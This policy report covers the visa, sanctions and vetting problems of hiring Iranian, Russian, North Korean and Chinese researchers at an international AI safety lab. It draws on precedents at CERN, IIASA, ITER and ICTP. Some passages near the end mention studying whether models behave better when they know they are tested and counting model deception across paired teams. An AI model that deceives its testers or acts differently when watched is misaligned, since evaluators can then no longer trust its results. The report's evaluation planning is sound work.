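Donald Trump signed Proclamation 10949 on 4 June 2025, using the same section 212(f) power as Proclamation 10043. The new proclamation suspended all entry by nationals of 12 countries, including Iran, and some entry by nationals of seven others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Proclamation of June 4, 2025* (2025). Proclamation 10998, published in the Federal Register as *Restricting and Limiting the Entry of Foreign Nationals* (2025), extended the restrictions to 39 countries from 1 January 2026 and kept the full ban on Iranians.

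According to NAFSA, an association for international education, the US government's official reasons for including Iran are that it is a state sponsor of terrorism, doesn't help the US identify security risks, and has failed to take back deported citizens. These complaints are about Iran's government, so Iranian applicants cannot answer them by showing that their own research is harmless.

The full ban also covers the H-1B and O-1 work visas, which C could use to avoid Proclamation 10043. Nigerians and Venezuelans face only a partial ban and can still apply for both. An Iranian needs one of a few exceptions, of which four could matter to a lab:

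- Permanent residents of the United States may enter.
- Dual nationals may enter on the passport of a country that is not on the list.
- Holders of G-1 to G-4 visas may enter, and these include employees of international organisations.
- The Secretary of State may admit a person whose travel would serve the national interest.

The ban also exempts people who were in the United States or had a valid visa when it took effect. The June version exempted close relatives of American citizens too, but the December version removed that exemption.

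The G visa is the most useful exception for the lab's founders. If the US government recognised the lab as an international organisation, the lab could employ an Iranian who had no chance of an ordinary work visa. Officials could still refuse the G visa on other grounds.

Courts have limited related policies but have not ended the entry ban. In June 2026 a judge rejected policies aimed at immigrants from the 39 countries, according to The National's *US judge rejects Trump policies aimed at immigrants from 39 countries* (2026). In August a judge struck down a separate freeze on immigrant visas for 75 countries, including Iran and Russia. The entry ban was still in force on 1 September, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump’s Travel Ban and Visa Pause, by Country*.

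Officials must review the list every 180 days. Turkmenistan regained access to student, exchange and visitor visas by improving its identity documents and sharing more information. Iran would probably need a much wider improvement in relations with Washington.

### Study and services

A 2012 law would remain in force even if a president lifted the ban. The U.S. Code's *Exclusion of citizens of Iran seeking education* requires the Secretary of State to refuse a visa to any Iranian who wants to take university courses to prepare for a career in Iran's energy sector or in nuclear science. It can also affect computer scientists who intend to use their skills in Iran's oil, gas or nuclear industries, according to the National Law Review. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, objected at the time that the wording left unclear how officials would judge a student's future career.

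The 2012 law should not stop E, who wants a job rather than a place on a course, but it could cause trouble if the lab trained doctoral students with an American university.

American sanctions on services depend mainly on where a person lives. An American institution generally needs a Treasury licence to employ someone in Iran or give them technical help. The rules also bind American citizens abroad, so an American at a European lab could break them by supervising a scientist in Tehran over video. Employing or helping an Iranian who has settled in Toronto does not normally require a licence.

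The Treasury has relaxed the rules for some academic work. UMBC's *Export Control Impact on Education* (2015) mentions a general licence for exchanges between American and Iranian universities. The licence was written for degree-granting institutions, so an independent lab should not rely on it. Published research is largely exempt from the sanctions, so E can read the lab's papers without anyone needing permission.

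Companies often restrict users in sanctioned countries more than a scientist would expect. In 2019 GitHub, an American site where programmers share code, cut off users in Iran from private projects. It restored full access in January 2021, after the US Treasury granted it a licence. If a lab keeps its code on American services, a remote worker in Iran could lose access in the same way.

### Leaving Iran and going back

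Iran's ordinary travel limits have little to do with AI. Men who have not completed military service or obtained an exemption need permission to go abroad. A married woman generally needs her husband's consent to get a passport. Graduates of free state universities may have to work in Iran for a time or repay the cost of their education before they can collect their degree certificates. Courts and security agencies can also ban individuals from leaving.

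The lab could help with some of this by paying a deposit or delaying a start date. It can do much less about the danger scientists face when they go home. Iranian authorities arrested Omid Kokabee, a physics student at the University of Texas, when he visited Iran in 2011. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison for cooperating with a hostile government, and he said he was being punished for refusing to do military research. Ahmadreza Djalali, an Iranian specialist in disaster medicine who lived in Sweden, accepted an invitation from Iranian universities in 2016. A court sentenced him to death for spying for Israel, which he denies. Sweden later made him a citizen, but this did not free him.

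These two men are among many thousands of Iranian scientists who have worked or studied abroad, most of whom travel home without being arrested. But neither man worked at a foreign-funded lab with access to secret AI models, and Iranian investigators might find that much more suspicious than a physics degree.

### Visas and sanctions for Russians

Russia is not among the 39 countries in the American ban, so a Russian can apply for a J or H-1B visa, subject to the usual security checks.

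The European Union is tightening its rules, mainly for short visits. In November 2025, the *Commission Implementing Decision of 6.11.2025* (2025) restricted multiple-entry visas for Russians who live in Russia and apply there. Long-stay visas for work and study remain available, according to Meduza's *The E.U. just tightened visa rules for Russians*. Russians with a residence permit in another country can apply from there, according to The Insider. A Russian postdoc in Serbia could still get one visa for several workshops at the lab, while a professor in Moscow would usually need a new visa each time. EU countries may also make exceptions for dissidents and other vulnerable people.

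EU policy is moving towards fewer visas for Russians. EU countries issued them more than 618,000 in 2025, up from the year before, but in December 2026 interior ministers agreed to restrict non-essential trips such as tourism (Meduza's *Russians got more EU visas in 2025 than the year before*, 2026). A conference visit might count as non-essential, but a two-year research job would be hard to describe that way. Some members go further than the EU requires. The Czech Republic, for example, stopped issuing most visas to Russians in 2022.

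One EU measure depends on what a person has done. The Brussels Times' *EU raises visa hurdles for Russian combatants in Ukraine* (2026) reports new guidance on a visa ban for people, including non-Russians, who have fought for Russia in Ukraine since February 2022.

Sanctions on institutes are a bigger obstacle for scientists who want to keep a job in Russia. In August 2022 the United States sanctioned Skoltech, a technical university near Moscow that MIT helped found. In October 2026 the EU announced its largest sanctions package so far, covering 1,569 people and organisations, mainly in Russia's military industry (Reddy, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*, 2026). A lab in the EU may not make money available to a listed institute, so it could not pay the institute to lend it a researcher. It could normally hire a researcher who had resigned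 from the institute, since sanctions on an institute do not extend to its former staff.

### Russian exit limits and treason trials

Russia can bar people from going abroad for up to five years after their access to highly classified information ends, and a commission can extend this to ten. Men summoned for military service through the electronic register can also lose the right to leave. An AI engineer at a private company who faces neither restriction can usually go. Several hundred thousand Russians, including many programmers, left in 2022, so the lab could recruit Russians without asking Moscow to send anyone.

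Treason law is more dangerous to scientists who stay in Russia or return. Since 2012 treason has included giving advice or other help to a foreign state or an international organisation in activities against Russia's security, even if the person reveals no secrets. The maximum sentence has been life since 2023. Another offence, "confidential cooperation" with a foreign or international organisation, carries up to eight years in prison. A prosecutor could try to charge someone who signed the lab's secrecy agreement with either offence.

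In 2022 Russian agents arrested Dmitry Kolker, a laser physicist with advanced cancer, over lectures he had given in China, and he died two days later. His family said the security service had approved the lectures. Courts later sentenced Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, who studied hypersonic flight at an institute in Novosibirsk, to 14 and 15 years in prison. Their colleagues wrote in an open letter that the institute had checked the scientists' publications for secrets, and said they themselves no longer knew how to do their jobs safely.

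The known cases mostly concern physics with military uses, so they may overstate the danger to someone who studies bias in AI models' answers. They are more relevant to a researcher who tests whether models can carry out cyber-attacks. The cases show that an employer's permission offers little protection, and that it can be dangerous to work even with a country friendly to the scientist's own, such as China.

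Scientists who have already left Russia avoid its exit controls, but their host country may still treat them harshly. In February 2025 American officials cancelled the visa of Kseniia Petrova, a Russian scientist at Harvard, over frog embryos she had not declared at the airport. They detained her for about four months, although she said she feared prison in Russia for protesting against the war in Ukraine.

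### UN limits on North Koreans

Four Security Council resolutions leave almost no lawful way to employ a North Korean citizen:

- Resolution 2270 of March 2016 requires states to prevent specialised training that could help North Korea build nuclear weapons or missiles, as the United Nations summarised it. The listed subjects include advanced computer simulation and related computer science.
- The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321 (2016)* (2016) suspends scientific cooperation with anyone whom the North Korean government sponsors. Medical exchanges are exempt. In most other fields, a host may proceed if it decides that the project won't help the weapons programmes and notifies the UN sanctions committee first.
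- The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2375 (2017)* (2017) forbids new work permits unless the committee approves them case by case.
- Resolution 2397 gave states until December 2019 to send home North Koreans who were earning income abroad. The full text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People’s Republic of Korea* (2017).

Under Resolution 2321, a host could perhaps justify a short, unpaid meeting on reporting AI accidents. A salaried post would need the committee's approval, which any one member could block because the committee works by consensus.

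Many countries ignore these duties. *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), by the 11-government Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad, mostly in China and Russia. Their government takes 80 to 90 per cent of their wages, which helps pay for its weapons. Russia has disguised some of these workers as students.

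Russia and North Korea also agreed in October 2026 to expand exchanges in AI (Sokolin, *North Korean, Russian education chiefs agree to boost exchanges in AI*, 2026). The lab should ask any Russian university about these exchanges before starting a joint project. It also needs to check the identity of remote contractors, because North Korean IT workers often use false names and can earn up to $10,000 a month.

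Most North Koreans who have escaped live in South Korea, which treats them as its own citizens. A lab can hire them on a South Korean passport, as it would any other South Korean. Resolution 2397 also exempts people whom refugee or human rights law protects from being sent back.

### Whether a lab could admit only the Chinese

A lab might reasonably put more effort into recruiting from China than from Russia or Iran, because neither has an AI industry as important as China's. It could therefore spend more on lawyers and recruiters in China, but the difference in importance is a poor reason to reject a good Iranian applicant who costs no more to hire than a Brazilian.

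Sanctions law is a better reason for refusing scientists, but its effect depends on their nationality. A lab in any country must refuse North Korean citizens who have no exemption. A lab in the United States cannot bring in most Iranians, but its founders are partly responsible for that if they knew about the ban when they chose the site. For Russians, the law mostly requires the lab to avoid particular institutes, so refusing all Russians would be the lab's own policy.

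Some European funders would support such a policy because of the invasion of Ukraine, which 141 countries condemned at the UN in March 2022. Ukrainian staff might also find it painful to work with someone from a Russian state institute. These are serious grounds for ending institutional ties, as CERN did in 2024 while continuing to work with Russians employed by institutes elsewhere. They are much weaker grounds for refusing a programmer who left Russia because of the war. A rule against nationals of countries that attack others would be hard to apply evenly, since the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

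People do not choose their first nationality, and Iranians need their government's approval to give theirs up. The Russian and Iranian governments may threaten an emigrant's relatives at home, whatever the emigrant believes. The Chinese government can do the same, so a lab that accepts this risk for C has no consistent reason to reject it for a Russian or an Iranian in the same position. The fairest policy would be to refuse people whom a sanctioned body employs or sends, and judge everyone else individually where the law allows.

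### E in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands

E, who has a doctorate in computer science and lives in Iran, has almost no chance of reaching a lab in the United States. No J, H-1B or O-1 visa is available, and E has no second passport. A national-interest exception is possible, but officials have little reason to grant one to a recent graduate without a well-known record. A G visa would be the best hope if the lab qualified as an international organisation. The United States has no embassy in Iran, so E would also have to travel for an interview. The National Law Review names Ankara, Dubai and Yerevan as the usual places.

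Britain has no comparable ban on Iranian workers. At an independent lab that sponsors no students, E would need a work visa but no ATAS certificate. At a university, officials could count both E's nationality and the international measures against Iran as risks, and E is probably too junior for a Global Talent visa. In July 2025, Britain put Iran and Russia, but not China, on the stricter tier of its foreign influence register, so people who act in Britain at the direction of either state must register. This should not affect E, who has no state employer, but it would affect a researcher sent by the Iranian government.

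The Netherlands may be E's best option. An approved research institution can sponsor a foreign scientist's residence permit, and the country has no general ban on Iranians. The Dutch government once barred Iranians from certain nuclear courses and sites to comply with a UN resolution, but the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the restriction was unjustified discrimination.

The UN requirement to prevent Iranians from receiving sensitive nuclear and missile training returned in September 2025, although Russia and China dispute its validity. Dutch officials might therefore examine E's project closely, and the proposed screening law could add another check. E would have a better chance with a post studying the reliability of published tests than with one on the team that tests unreleased models for weapons knowledge.

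In either European country, the lab should start E's contract only after E has left Iran. Otherwise an American colleague could break US sanctions by helping E prepare for the job.

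## Vetting and access inside the lab

A researcher who has a visa and any clearance the host state requires still needs the lab's permission to open its models, code and data. Older institutions have also had to decide what access to give staff from rival states, among them CERN, ITER, the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) near Vienna and the International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste. CERN, ITER and IIASA have also been through a political break between the countries involved.

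### CERN and the Russian institutes

Most scientists at CERN are "users", who work for a university or institute elsewhere and take part in CERN's experiments. Tsesmelis (2024) counted 2,007 users from American institutes at the end of 2023, 779 from Russian ones and 414 from Chinese ones. The United States is only an observer at CERN, while China and Iran have cooperation agreements.

Scientists become CERN users through their employers. The documents that CERN lists beside its *Annual Statistics* include a declaration by the home institution and a handbook on its legal responsibility for its people. A user's citizenship matters less than their employer. According to CERN's *Annual Users Statistics 2020* (2021), 917 of the 1,839 users from American institutes were American citizens, while 298 of the 334 users from Chinese institutes were Chinese. C, the postdoc with a Harbin degree, could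 therefore go to CERN through C's current employer, a foreign university.

When CERN ended its cooperation with Russia, it excluded scientists by institutional affiliation rather than nationality. It suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and in December 2023 its council decided not to renew the cooperation agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024. The council's resolution, reproduced in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, exempts "scientists of Russian nationality affiliated with other institutes".

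About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the war, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). The day before CERN's agreement with Russia ended, blue News' *Cern ends collaboration with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) put the number at fewer than 350, most of whom did not live in Geneva. The difference is a poor measure of how many people CERN forced out, because several hundred of the original 1,000 belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow, an international body that kept its own agreement, and others had found new employers.

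CERN spent more than two years helping people make that move. It gave priority to those who could not safely return to Russia and those needed for the accelerator or experiments. About 90 found posts at European or American institutes and stayed. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave, but they kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

The exception for the Joint Institute is harder to defend. The institute can continue existing projects with their current scientists but cannot start new ones. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist at CERN, told Physics Today that nearly 80 per cent of the institute's budget and 93 per cent of its employees come from Russia. Supporters of the exception want to keep a channel open for after the war.

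If an AI safety lab adopted CERN's rule and the United States and China broke off relations, C would keep working but B, the Beijing professor, would have to leave. B could stay only by giving up the professorship, and with it much of the standing that would make Chinese officials believe B's account of the lab's results.

### IIASA and the American withdrawal

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) is the closest Cold War precedent, because Americans and Soviets ran it together. McDonald (1998), in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, traces it to a 1966 White House plan to build links with the Soviet bloc. Scientific bodies from 12 countries founded IIASA in 1972 to study shared problems such as energy and pollution. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to pay a third of the budget. An American became director, and a Soviet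 official chaired the council.

The first director, Howard Raiffa, had to choose Soviet researchers from lists that the Soviet member organisation drew up. He could reject everyone on a list, and the Soviets could then add names. By the end of his three-year term, the lists no longer restricted him, and he and his successor began to ask for particular people.

Raiffa also gave every researcher a fixed-term contract, partly because he could not tell in advance which Eastern candidates would do well. The Soviets wanted contracts of at least two years but accepted shorter ones after several of their appointments had gone disastrously.

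IIASA dealt with spying mainly by doing no confidential research, which left nothing to steal. Raiffa never locked his office and tolerated colleagues with likely intelligence ties. McDonald thinks the Soviet and East European ones were mostly watching their own countrymen. Even so, a British magazine alleged in 1981 that Arkady Belozerov, IIASA's Soviet secretary, had taken part in espionage over North Sea oil. Belozerov denied it, but resigned at once and went home.

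The Reagan administration was already cutting its support for IIASA. In October 1981 the head of the US National Science Foundation blamed "budget stringencies and other priorities" in a memo, *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (1981). By March 1982 the White House was also citing Soviet abuse of the institute and martial law in Poland. The US National Academy of Sciences left at the end of that year, and Britain's Royal Society withdrew too.

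American membership survived because IIASA's members were scientific organisations, not governments. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the seat in January 1983 and raised $1.15 million that year, 57 per cent of the dues. From 1984 the US government would consider funding individual projects after a security review, and each proposal took 14 or 15 months. Full political support returned only as the Cold War ended. By then IIASA had changed its computer connections and its procedures for American export rules.

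A private academy could also maintain American membership in an AI safety lab, but it could not replace everything the US government provides. American companies might refuse to lend unreleased models to a lab that their government had publicly called a security risk.

### ITER and ICTP

ITER, the fusion project in southern France, employs Russians, Chinese and Americans in the same buildings. Of its 1,092 staff at the end of 2025, 103 came from Russia, 100 from China and 42 from the United States, according to ITER's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026).

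ITER's admission rule is nearly the reverse of CERN's. According to ITER's *Recruitment FAQs*, applicants must be citizens of a member and apply under that nationality. The member's "domestic agency" then decides whether to nominate them, and ITER's *Recruitment process* describes no way to bypass this step. So C would need a nomination from the Chinese agency despite living and working abroad. E, the Iranian computer scientist, could not apply because Iran is not a member.

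Russians kept their jobs at ITER after the invasion of Ukraine. The project's rules contain no way to expel a member, as a White House spokesperson told Ambrose (2022), in *US Restricts Science Collaborations with Russia*. In June 2026 ITER signed a new agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute on joint research and the training of young scientists (ITER, 2026). The lack of an expulsion rule protects staff very well, but it also leaves the European Union, which pays almost half the cost, with no lawful way to remove a state whose war it opposes. Governments aware of this may refuse to sign the same terms for an AI lab.

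ICTP has the broadest admission terms of the four. It exists mainly to help scientists from developing countries, and some of its courses are open to graduates from any UN member state. ICTP's *Associates Programme* lists Yasaman Farzan, a physicist from Tehran, among its success stories.

Admitting North Koreans is especially difficult. 38 North's *Intangible Transfer of Technology (ITT)* (2023) found signs that Jong Kwang Hyok, a North Korean scholar, had been affiliated with ICTP and a neighbouring institute, and had worked with foreign colleagues until as late as 2020. By then, UN rules restricted the teaching of advanced physics to North Koreans. 38 North does not establish that Jong learned anything useful for weapons, but his case shows that an institution open to every UN member still has to check the work of individual visitors.

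### Why physics is easier to share than AI

The weights of an AI model fit on a few portable drives, so the safety lab faces a risk of theft that CERN does not face with its 27-kilometre accelerator. CERN also publishes its results openly, and knowing how a Higgs boson decays gives no army an advantage, whereas a test result from the safety lab might show how to break into a bank.

Another difference is that the lab would borrow its most important models from companies that compete with the employers of some of its staff. Public money built CERN's machines, so its members could decide among themselves who uses them.

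ITER is a better comparison than CERN, because fusion technology has industrial value and staff handle confidential designs. But ITER's members joined to share that technology, and each expects to use it at home. A safety lab has to promise developers that its members will not share or use their technology in this way. The precedents are therefore a good guide for the lab's open work but a weak one for its work on unreleased models. Allegations of spying damaged IIASA even though it had no secrets, which is discouraging for a lab that would hold confidential models.

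### Nomination or open application

The lab could let governments nominate candidates, as ITER does, or take applications directly. Nomination makes governments more likely to grant exit permits, but it brings the problems of state-selected delegates and lets Beijing veto Chinese citizens who left the country years ago. Some nominees will also be poor researchers, as IIASA discovered.

Open applications let the lab choose its own scientists, but it may spend months selecting someone in Beijing and then find that a ministry refuses to let them go.

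The lab should fill most posts by open application and a few, for work such as verification, by nomination. For the nominated posts, it should be able to reject a whole list of candidates and ask for more names, as Howard Raiffa could at IIASA. It should also never require a nomination for applicants who live outside the country that would nominate them. With that change to ITER's system, a Chinese scientist living abroad could apply without Beijing's consent.

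### What to check, and who should check it

Screening by nationality or former university is quick and cheap, but it treats C like an army engineer with the same passport or degree. Screening each person takes longer but is more useful. 38 North suggests reading a scientist's publications and tracing their co-authors. 38 North used this method to map North Korean nuclear scientists, and it distinguished a group working on lithium-6, which has weapons uses, from another working on a civilian type of fusion. The lab could do the same for C by looking at who supervised C's work at Harbin and what the supervisor went on to publish. It would learn much less about A, the company engineer, because companies keep much of their work secret.

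The lab also can't tell from a good publication record whether a scientist is under pressure from their government. Jong shared a contact address with other North Korean scholars, and it led to an information technology agency in Pyongyang. UN experts have reported that North Korea orders its scholars abroad to send reports home. 38 North therefore recommends written limits on access even for people who have passed screening. The lab could apply such limits to Chinese staff too, since their relatives might come under pressure.

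Who does the vetting matters as much as how it is done. The host country's security service has the most information, but it will rarely explain a refusal, and Beijing would see its decisions as hostile. A panel of lab staff could give reasons and hear appeals, but it would have no access to intelligence. Developers will also want a say because their models are at risk.

Vetting can be divided among the host state, an international panel and the developers whose models the lab studies. The host state would do its checks when it issues the visa, and the lab would not repeat them. A panel with members from several countries would verify each person's identity, career, income and outside obligations. A developer could object within 30 days, with written reasons, to a named person working on its unreleased model. That person would then move to another project and keep the job. Because some developers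 might object to every Chinese scientist, the lab should publish the number of objections by developer and turn down models from developers that never accept anyone from a rival state.

### Levels of access

Setting access separately for each kind of material makes more sense for the lab than ranking people on a single scale from "trusted" to "untrusted". Someone who studies how an older model works internally needs its weights but not the results of cyber tests, while a cyber tester may need those results but never the weights.

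| Material | All staff | Members of the project | A few named people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Published work and most drafts | Drafts about unreleased models | Drafts that describe a usable weakness |
| Code | Software for running tests | Secret test questions | Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities |
| Test results | Results on released models | Ordinary results on unreleased models | Results on cyber-attacks or weapons |
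| Models | Released models, with weights where public | Unreleased models through an API | Weights of unreleased models |

Everyone would start with the access listed in the first column, and a project leader would have to explain why a person needed more. Nobody, of any nationality, should be able to copy unreleased weights acting alone, because a developer's own employee can steal files, as happened at Google. The lab should also cap and log the number of questions each person sends through an API, to make it harder to train an imitation of the model on its answers.

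American export controls on showing technology or source code to foreigners can apply even in laboratories abroad, according to 38 North. A developer might therefore need a licence before C could read its code in Europe. The rules generally depend on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so the developer might not need one for a colleague who had become Canadian. The rules don't cover published material. Access to a model through an API is easier to arrange than access to its code because it reveals no source code.

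Conversation is the weak point of any such system. People who eat lunch together talk about their work, and even a facial expression can reveal that a test went badly. The plans that 38 North recommends would restrict topics of conversation as well as files. A lab could enforce those conversation limits for a handful of dangerous results. If it tried to restrict every topic, staff would stop discussing research with each other, and those discussions are the main reason to put them in one building.

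### A two-class staff

If most Chinese researchers stay in the first column while Americans move to the third, the lab will have two classes of staff. Those in the first column will miss the best projects, publish less and leave sooner. The political loss could be worse, because a Chinese scientist who never saw the evidence cannot vouch for it in Beijing. The lab would then have the drawbacks of admitting rival-state scientists but lose much of the benefit.

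If only American companies lend models, the imbalance will remain. Chinese companies could partly correct it by lending theirs too. Chinese staff could then have fuller access to some Chinese systems and Americans to some American ones, so each group would face restrictions, but on different systems. Both could work together on released models from either country.

Unequal access may also be illegal. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the US Justice Department accused it of discriminating against some foreign workers while checking their status under export rules. British equality law treats nationality as part of race, but allows proportionate steps to protect national security. A lab that barred all Chinese citizens from using a certain model without assessing them individually would find it difficult to justify the rule as proportionate. It could much more easily defend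 a decision about one person if it had recorded its reasons.

A treaty-based lab would probably have immunity from such lawsuits. CERN and ITER staff take employment disputes to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, after internal appeals. The lab should accept the same tribunal's jurisdiction, and it should let an independent member of the panel see any secret reason for denying access. Otherwise, a manager could cite security to deny access to a colleague they dislike.

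### Contracts and outside jobs

ITER offers renewable contracts of up to five years. Fixed terms suit a lab that cannot be sure of its recruits, because it can let a bad appointment expire without accusing anyone of spying. They also reassure employers who want their staff back. But the lab loses knowledge whenever someone leaves, and researchers in their last year may be applying for jobs at the companies whose models they test.

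Nobody should test a model made by their employer, a recent employer or a company that has offered them a job. This rule would bar A from testing the models A knows best. If Chinese export rules allow it, A could still explain to colleagues how such models usually fail and leave the scoring to them.

Secondment, in which a researcher keeps a job at home, creates a longer-lasting conflict. ITER permits it for some professional staff but requires direct employment for senior managers and for security and safety posts. It also has a scheme for "project associates" from institutes in member countries. Of the 219 associates at the end of 2025, 152 came from India, 16 from Russia and 15 from China. The lab could copy both arrangements. B could come on secondment and keep the Beijing professorship, but would not decide who gets access to what.

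All staff should declare outside income, titles and promises to return, and update the declaration every year. An honest declaration would protect D, the China-born American, as well as the lab.

### What the lab publishes

IIASA's Eastern members and Japan initially wanted national organisations to approve publications in advance. IIASA avoided this by printing a notice that each paper expressed only its authors' views. The safety lab should refuse governments a veto in the same way, but a notice would not be enough for a paper that reveals a developer's secrets or a way to attack a power grid.

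Two reviewers from different countries could check such papers within 30 days. They could remove a dangerous detail or a trade secret, but not alter a conclusion. If they disagreed, the director would decide and record why. These removals would sometimes leave outsiders without enough detail to check a finding, such as that a model had deceived its testers. Chinese readers would have good reason to doubt such a finding about an American model if only American authors had seen the full data, as would American readers if only Chinese authors had seen the data on a Chinese model. At least one author from each side should therefore see the complete results whenever the developer and the law allow.

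### Taking part without moving

Some rival-state scientists could contribute without taking a two-year post.

| Arrangement | Permissions still needed | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits of one or two months | Exit permit and visa each time, perhaps clearance | Designing tests, training, resolving disagreements | A refusal can interrupt the project |
| Remote fellowship | Export and sanctions rules, perhaps clearance | Work on released models and open code | The lab cannot see who else is at the screen |
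| Paired teams | Usually none to travel, but employers may have to approve | Checking important results | Neither team can examine the other's secret models |

ICTP has the best-developed system of visits. It has about 130 permanent staff and hosts up to 4,000 scientists a year, according to Physics Today's *The constant yet ever-changing Abdus Salam International Centre for Theoretical Physics*. Its younger associates hold six-year awards that pay for three trips of 30 to 60 days each. Associates keep their jobs at home, which ICTP sees as a way to reduce brain drain. Beijing might like that, and a university could spare B for two months far more easily than for two years.

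The lab could invite junior researchers to a summer school on testing released models, and get to know them before giving them access to anything sensitive. IIASA began a summer programme for young scientists in 1977 with ten places, and by 1998 it had more than fifty. McDonald counts it as a success for both training and later recruitment.

Remote work avoids exit controls and visas. Physicists already often work this way, and the doctoral students who left CERN kept their data for a year. But CERN's data would be of little use to a thief. A remote fellow of the safety lab should have only the material that is open to all staff, since police in the fellow's country could demand the password or watch the fellow work. Remote work can also still raise legal problems, since American sanctions could affect E in Iran and British universities may require clearance before someone starts work from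 abroad.

Paired teams are the most promising option for B. One team would work at the lab and the other at B's university. They would first agree in writing on a question, a released model and a scoring rule. Each would then run the test on its own computers, and they would exchange code and results on the same day so that neither could adjust its figures to match the other's.

Suppose each team gives a model 1,000 tasks, and the first records deception in 80 of them and the second in 95. If the tasks are independent, chance alone would produce a gap of up to about 25 in 19 out of 20 such comparisons, so these results agree. If the second team had recorded 140, the teams would need to look for a cause, such as a different version of the model or a vague definition of deception. Once the results agree, B could tell officials in Beijing that a Chinese team had obtained the result itself, which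 is more persuasive than B's account of work in a foreign laboratory.

Pairing teams in different countries works well for models that anyone can download. For an unreleased model, each team could run the same software on its own country's systems and exchange only the scores, but each would have to trust the other's scores. A flaw in the shared test can also affect both teams' results. Paired teams could do much of the lab's open work, but the most sensitive testing would still need people in the same place.

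### Researcher C on a testing project

The lab has offered C a two-year post on the team that tests unreleased models. In this example, C would study whether models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. The project would require access to strong models but not to their weights, and it would not involve weapons or cyber-attacks. The stages below would apply to every new member of the team, including Americans.

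| Stage | Access | What C needs for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Before arrival | Published papers and code | The panel checks C's career, income and obligations |
| Months 1 to 3 | Test software, released models and results on them | A working test and a clean access log |
| Months 4 to 9 | The project's secret questions, and an older restricted model through an API | The developer's consent and any export licence |
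| Months 10 to 20 | One unreleased model through an API, with the project's results | No further stage |
| Months 21 to 24 | The project's existing results, for writing up | Not applicable |

Before C arrives, the panel should ask what C studied at Harbin, who paid for it, and whether any scholarship requires C to return to China or report to anyone. It should also ask whether C expects pressure from officials, and make clear that C will not lose the job for truthfully answering yes. The limits on access exist partly because C may still hide such pressure.

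In the first three months, C would build the test on released models, including Chinese ones, where C's knowledge of the language helps. The secret questions come later because a developer that obtained them could train its model to pass. If C's host country ties its clearance to the project, the lab should describe all these stages in the original application so C does not need a new certificate in month 10.

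If the developer of the unreleased model objected to C, C would hand the finished test to a colleague, who would run it and return whatever scores the developer allowed C to see. C could remain an author for designing the test, though the paper should state which authors saw the full results. This would be a loss for C, but a smaller one than dismissal, and the lab would still have a better test than it could have built without C.

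C would not receive the model's weights or the results of other teams' cyber tests at any stage, because the project doesn't need them. The same restriction would apply to D if D joined the team. Either could ask to move to a project that needed the weights or test results, and the panel would consider the person and the new project together.

The lab should suspend everyone's remote access during private trips abroad and forbid anyone to take a work computer on them. If C went to see family in China and officials demanded a password, C could truthfully say it would not work. If the officials stopped C from leaving, the lab should keep paying C's salary for a fixed period and keep C's access suspended.

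C's access would end on the last day of the contract, but the duty of confidentiality would continue. C could keep the published code and the data on released models, but not the records from the unreleased model. If relations between the funders collapsed before the contract ended, C should be able to finish it, because C works for the lab and not for a Chinese institution. The founders should write this guarantee into the lab's rules at the start, along with a year's notice for anyone whose home institution loses its right to take part.

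## Which sites could host both Americans and Chinese

The lab could use the same access rules in Geneva, Abu Dhabi or Shanghai, but its location would affect which researchers could get there and how safely they could leave. A site that suits both Americans and Chinese has to pass five tests:

1. Entry: the host admits Chinese AI researchers, including people from universities on foreign security lists.
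2. Exit: Beijing lets researchers in China travel there.
3. Americans: US citizens can work there lawfully and without an unusual risk of detention.
4. Return: people from both countries can go home afterwards without losing a job, a passport or their liberty.
5. Crisis: the lab could keep its staff through new sanctions, a spying allegation or a military confrontation.

The host government controls only the first test and part of the third. Beijing decides the second, and the fourth depends on how each researcher's own government behaves. The founders have most influence over the fifth, through the agreement they sign and the country where they register the lab.

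China's published exit rules do not rank destinations, but in early 2025 officials advised AI researchers about travel to the United States in particular. Beijing would probably agree more readily to a post in a third country. This would help A, the company engineer, only a little, because A probably needs approval for any foreign trip.

### Where the two sides already meet

Senior scientists from China and the West still meet in person at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), small meetings about the most serious risks. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five so far: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026. Two leading Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, went to London and signed a statement on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse with Stuart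 Russell of Berkeley and others.

The London meeting shows that in 2026 Beijing was still letting some prominent AI scientists visit a close American ally. But it lasted three days and took place before the September exit rules, so it is weak evidence that officials would let an engineer like A leave for two years.

Singapore hosted a larger gathering in April 2025, when more than 100 people from universities, companies and governments met to agree on priorities for safety research (Singapore AI Safety Institute (AISI), *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025). They came from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Contributors to the resulting document included Zhang and Xue Lan of Tsinghua as well as Russell and other Americans. A second exchange in 2026 updated the priorities and added a report on AI agents (Singapore AISI, *Singapore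 AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report*).

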